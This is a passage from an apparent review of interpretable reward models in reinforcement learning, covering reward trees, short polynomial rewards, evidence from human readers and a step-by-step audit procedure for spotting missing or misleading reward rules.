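In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and must also keep the cart on its track. Heatmaps of the four-leaf tree showed rules about the pole's angle but no clear limit on the cart's position. In the training runs, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the labels gave little information about that limit. The lack of a clear limit made no difference when agents started from the usual position. When they started at the edge of the track, an agent trained on the true reward scored 172.0, while those trained on the learned rewards all failed. Kalra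 and Brown call this "silent misalignment". They could see the problem in the tree before training any agent, though they already knew to look for a limit on position.

The two Atari games gave mixed results. Kalra and Brown also trained versions with a penalty that made each rule send states left and right equally often. With the penalty, the soft reward scored 29.3 on Breakout and the hard one 15.0, so soft rewards scored higher in three of the four comparisons across the two games. None of the trees, soft or hard, scored close to the network. Reading the trees still showed that the Breakout tree rewarded missing bricks rather than hitting them. The Beam Rider tree gave no reward for destroying an enemy ship, apparently because the yellow flash that follows also appears when the player loses a life.

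*GRACE* (2025), which uses a language model to write rewards as program code from demonstrations, ran into the same tension. Its default rewards sometimes gave agents too little guidance, so it added terms that reward partial progress. These terms add to what an auditor must read, and they describe what helps an agent learn, which may differ from what the expert wanted. A sensible compromise is to keep hard leaves for the reward and put the guidance in a separate potential-based term, which cannot change the optimal policy.

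### Short formulas instead of regions

A reward can also be transparent without a partition. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward that is a short polynomial from demonstrations. The candidate features are the state variables and all products of two of them. Matching the averages of these features matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states. The method estimates the probability of each demonstrated run from the density of the data at the states it passes through. It keeps the features that best predict that probability, then fits their weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

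Selecting features helped most on CartPole, where the agent scored 454.9 out of 500 with the selected features, 114.7 with all the candidates, and 92.9 with hand-picked features. On a pendulum and a two-link swinging arm, using all the candidates worked about as well as selecting among them. Baimukashev and colleagues believe that fewer features make a reward easier to interpret, but they did not measure interpretability.

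*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* extends the method to products of three variables and to simulated walking robots. Its rewards have 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the neural networks in two adversarial methods. Its agents scored higher than those trained with either adversarial method on all four robots. On Walker2d, its agent averaged 3,108, compared with 1,856 for the better adversarial method and 4,242 for the expert. The paper also edits a reward by hand. Doubling the weight on forward speed raised HalfCheetah's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered it to 0.09, although speeds varied a lot within each setting.

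HalfCheetah's reward has 12 terms, and s₀ appears in four of them, each time multiplied by something else, so its effect depends on several other values. The paper interprets the negative coefficient on s₂ as a penalty on motor effort, but s₂ occurs only in products, such as −0.38 s₂s₆. Since the variables are centred on zero, that term is a penalty when s₂ and s₆ have the same sign and a bonus when they have opposite signs. Even the people who built the formula misread it, so other readers could too. A tree leaf would have needed more rules to express the same reward, but each rule would have had only one meaning.

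### How a readable reward misleads

The most obvious obstacle to reading a partitioned reward is its size. Kalra and Brown found their depth-4 tree hard to interpret even though it performed well. A tree needs fewer leaves if a single question can divide a variable at more than one threshold, as in *Literati* (2026), a method for classification trees. On one dataset, its 25-leaf tree matched the training accuracy of a 35-leaf tree, and on another, its 20-leaf tree matched that of a 40-leaf tree. But each question takes longer to understand, so the reduction in leaves overstates the gain in readability. Comparing Choi and Kim's four composite features with FIRL's 21 can overstate the gain too, since a reader has to add up all the composites that apply.

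Correlated variables are more dangerous because the resulting rules look clear. In one of Bewley and Lecue's tests, 62 people labelled runs of a simulated car that had to reach a goal. The car always started facing right, and in most successful runs it drove straight ahead, so the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line. Some agents then drove straight ahead when the goal was behind them. The labels were sensible, but the runs people saw were not enough to distinguish reaching the goal from driving straight.

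Two quite different trees can also produce the same behaviour, so a plausible rule found in one tree is only one of many explanations. For example, a tree with no limit on position scored a perfect 200 from CartPole's usual start.

Stability has had less attention than size. Bewley and Lecue say their trees were much more robust to small changes in the data than the alternatives they tried. In the aircraft study, the rules tended to stabilize as labels accumulated, and repeated runs ended with similar numbers of leaves, though that doesn't guarantee similar rules.

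### Evidence from human readers

In all these examples, the people who read the reward had built the method, and they usually knew the true reward as well. The examples show that reading the reward is possible. To measure whether reading it helps, a study would need other readers, a task they can get right or wrong, and a comparison with another way of presenting the same reward.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of reward explanation. As rewards gained features, people had to do more mental work and understood them less. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Grouping features into broader concepts was next best, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

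Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured the complexity and distortion of such groupings in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Complexity is the number of bits of information that a grouping keeps about the features, and distortion is the error in predicting the reward from the group. In two tasks, more complex groupings were associated with a higher reported workload, and greater distortion was associated with a poorer understanding of which features mattered. Greater distortion was also associated with a poorer understanding of the agent's policy, but only in the simpler task, which involved moving around a grid. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the displays in the other task were too complicated.

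A partition is a grouping of this kind. Its complexity is the entropy of the cells, which is 3 bits for eight equally visited cells and 6 bits for 64. The measure gives almost no weight to rarely visited cells. The suspicious leaf in the Chase tree held one step out of roughly 4,000 and added about 0.003 bits, but a planner could still choose actions that lead straight to it.

Recent studies measure a variety of things, and none of them tests readers of a reward tree.

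| Study | What people did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) | Practitioners chose between reward functions, with or without information on how well each matched a set of preferences | Time, correct choices and opinions |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) | People gave a robot arm new demonstrations, in some conditions after it named a feature it was unsure about | True reward of the behaviour chosen by a reward fitted to those demonstrations |
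| *ReShap* (2026) | 50 people used a decision tree to predict actions in Ms. Pac-Man | Accuracy, response time and trust |

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 91% of the practitioners said the extra information improved their understanding, and 64% liked the bare reward function least. These percentages reflect opinions and are consistent with a group as small as 11. Still, one participant complained of having to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". A leaf's rule is easier to judge when shown with a few runs that pass through it.

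*Robots That Know What to Ask* has the strongest measure, because it scores what people do with an explanation. However, its explanations always named the right feature, and a real system's sometimes would not. The tree in *ReShap* is a policy rather than a reward, and the study tested no other model, so it can show that people can follow a tree but not that a tree helps. Other work, such as *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), does not test readers. That paper builds rewards from named concepts such as helpfulness, and scores how efficiently the model learns the concepts and how well it predicts preferences.

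Researchers could test a reward tree simply and directly by giving one group of people the tree and another group only videos of the agent, then asking both groups which of two new runs the reward favours and what the agent will do after a corridor closes.

### An audit procedure

Before reading the tree, the auditor should list the rules the reward ought to contain. A missing rule is easy to overlook in a tree that otherwise makes sense, as the CartPole and Chase trees show.

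1. Inspect the largest leaves. Rank them by demonstrated steps, by the steps of the planned policy and by volume. A leaf with a large volume and few demonstrated steps is mostly guesswork. Count the separate runs behind each leaf as well, because 30 steps from four runs are closer to four pieces of evidence than to 30. Where the true reward is unknown, look at a few recorded states from opposite corners of the leaf and ask whether they deserve the same value.
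2. Trace the high-reward states. Follow the rules from each of the best-paid leaves back to the runs that support it. With preference labels, list the comparisons between runs that enter the leaf and runs that avoid it. With demonstrations, refit without the supporting runs, since a likelihood doesn't divide into shares that one can look up. If removing one run changes the leaf's reward drastically, collect more data there before using it.
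3. Perturb inputs across boundaries. Take a state just inside each important boundary, move it just outside and check that the change in reward corresponds to something real. In a maze that Bewley and Lecue tested, the best-paid rectangle extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short of eating. Then cross the boundaries on the list of expected rules. Moving an upright pole's cart from 2.3 to 2.5, just past the end of its permitted range, should reduce the reward, and if nothing happens, the rule is missing. Change related variables together, because an aircraft can't alter its altitude relative to a fixed runway without altering its distance or position too.
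4. Refit on resampled data. Draw whole runs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, regrow the tree from its root, and repeat this 100 times. Compare the rewards at a fixed list of states as well as the rules, since trees with different rules may agree almost everywhere. Each resample leaves out any given run about 37% of the time, so a leaf that rests on one run should vanish at least that often. A rule that survives nearly every refit is not a quirk of a few runs, but it can still be wrong. The car's corridor rule would probably survive, because almost every resample would be full of goals straight ahead. Only runs with the goal behind the car would expose it.
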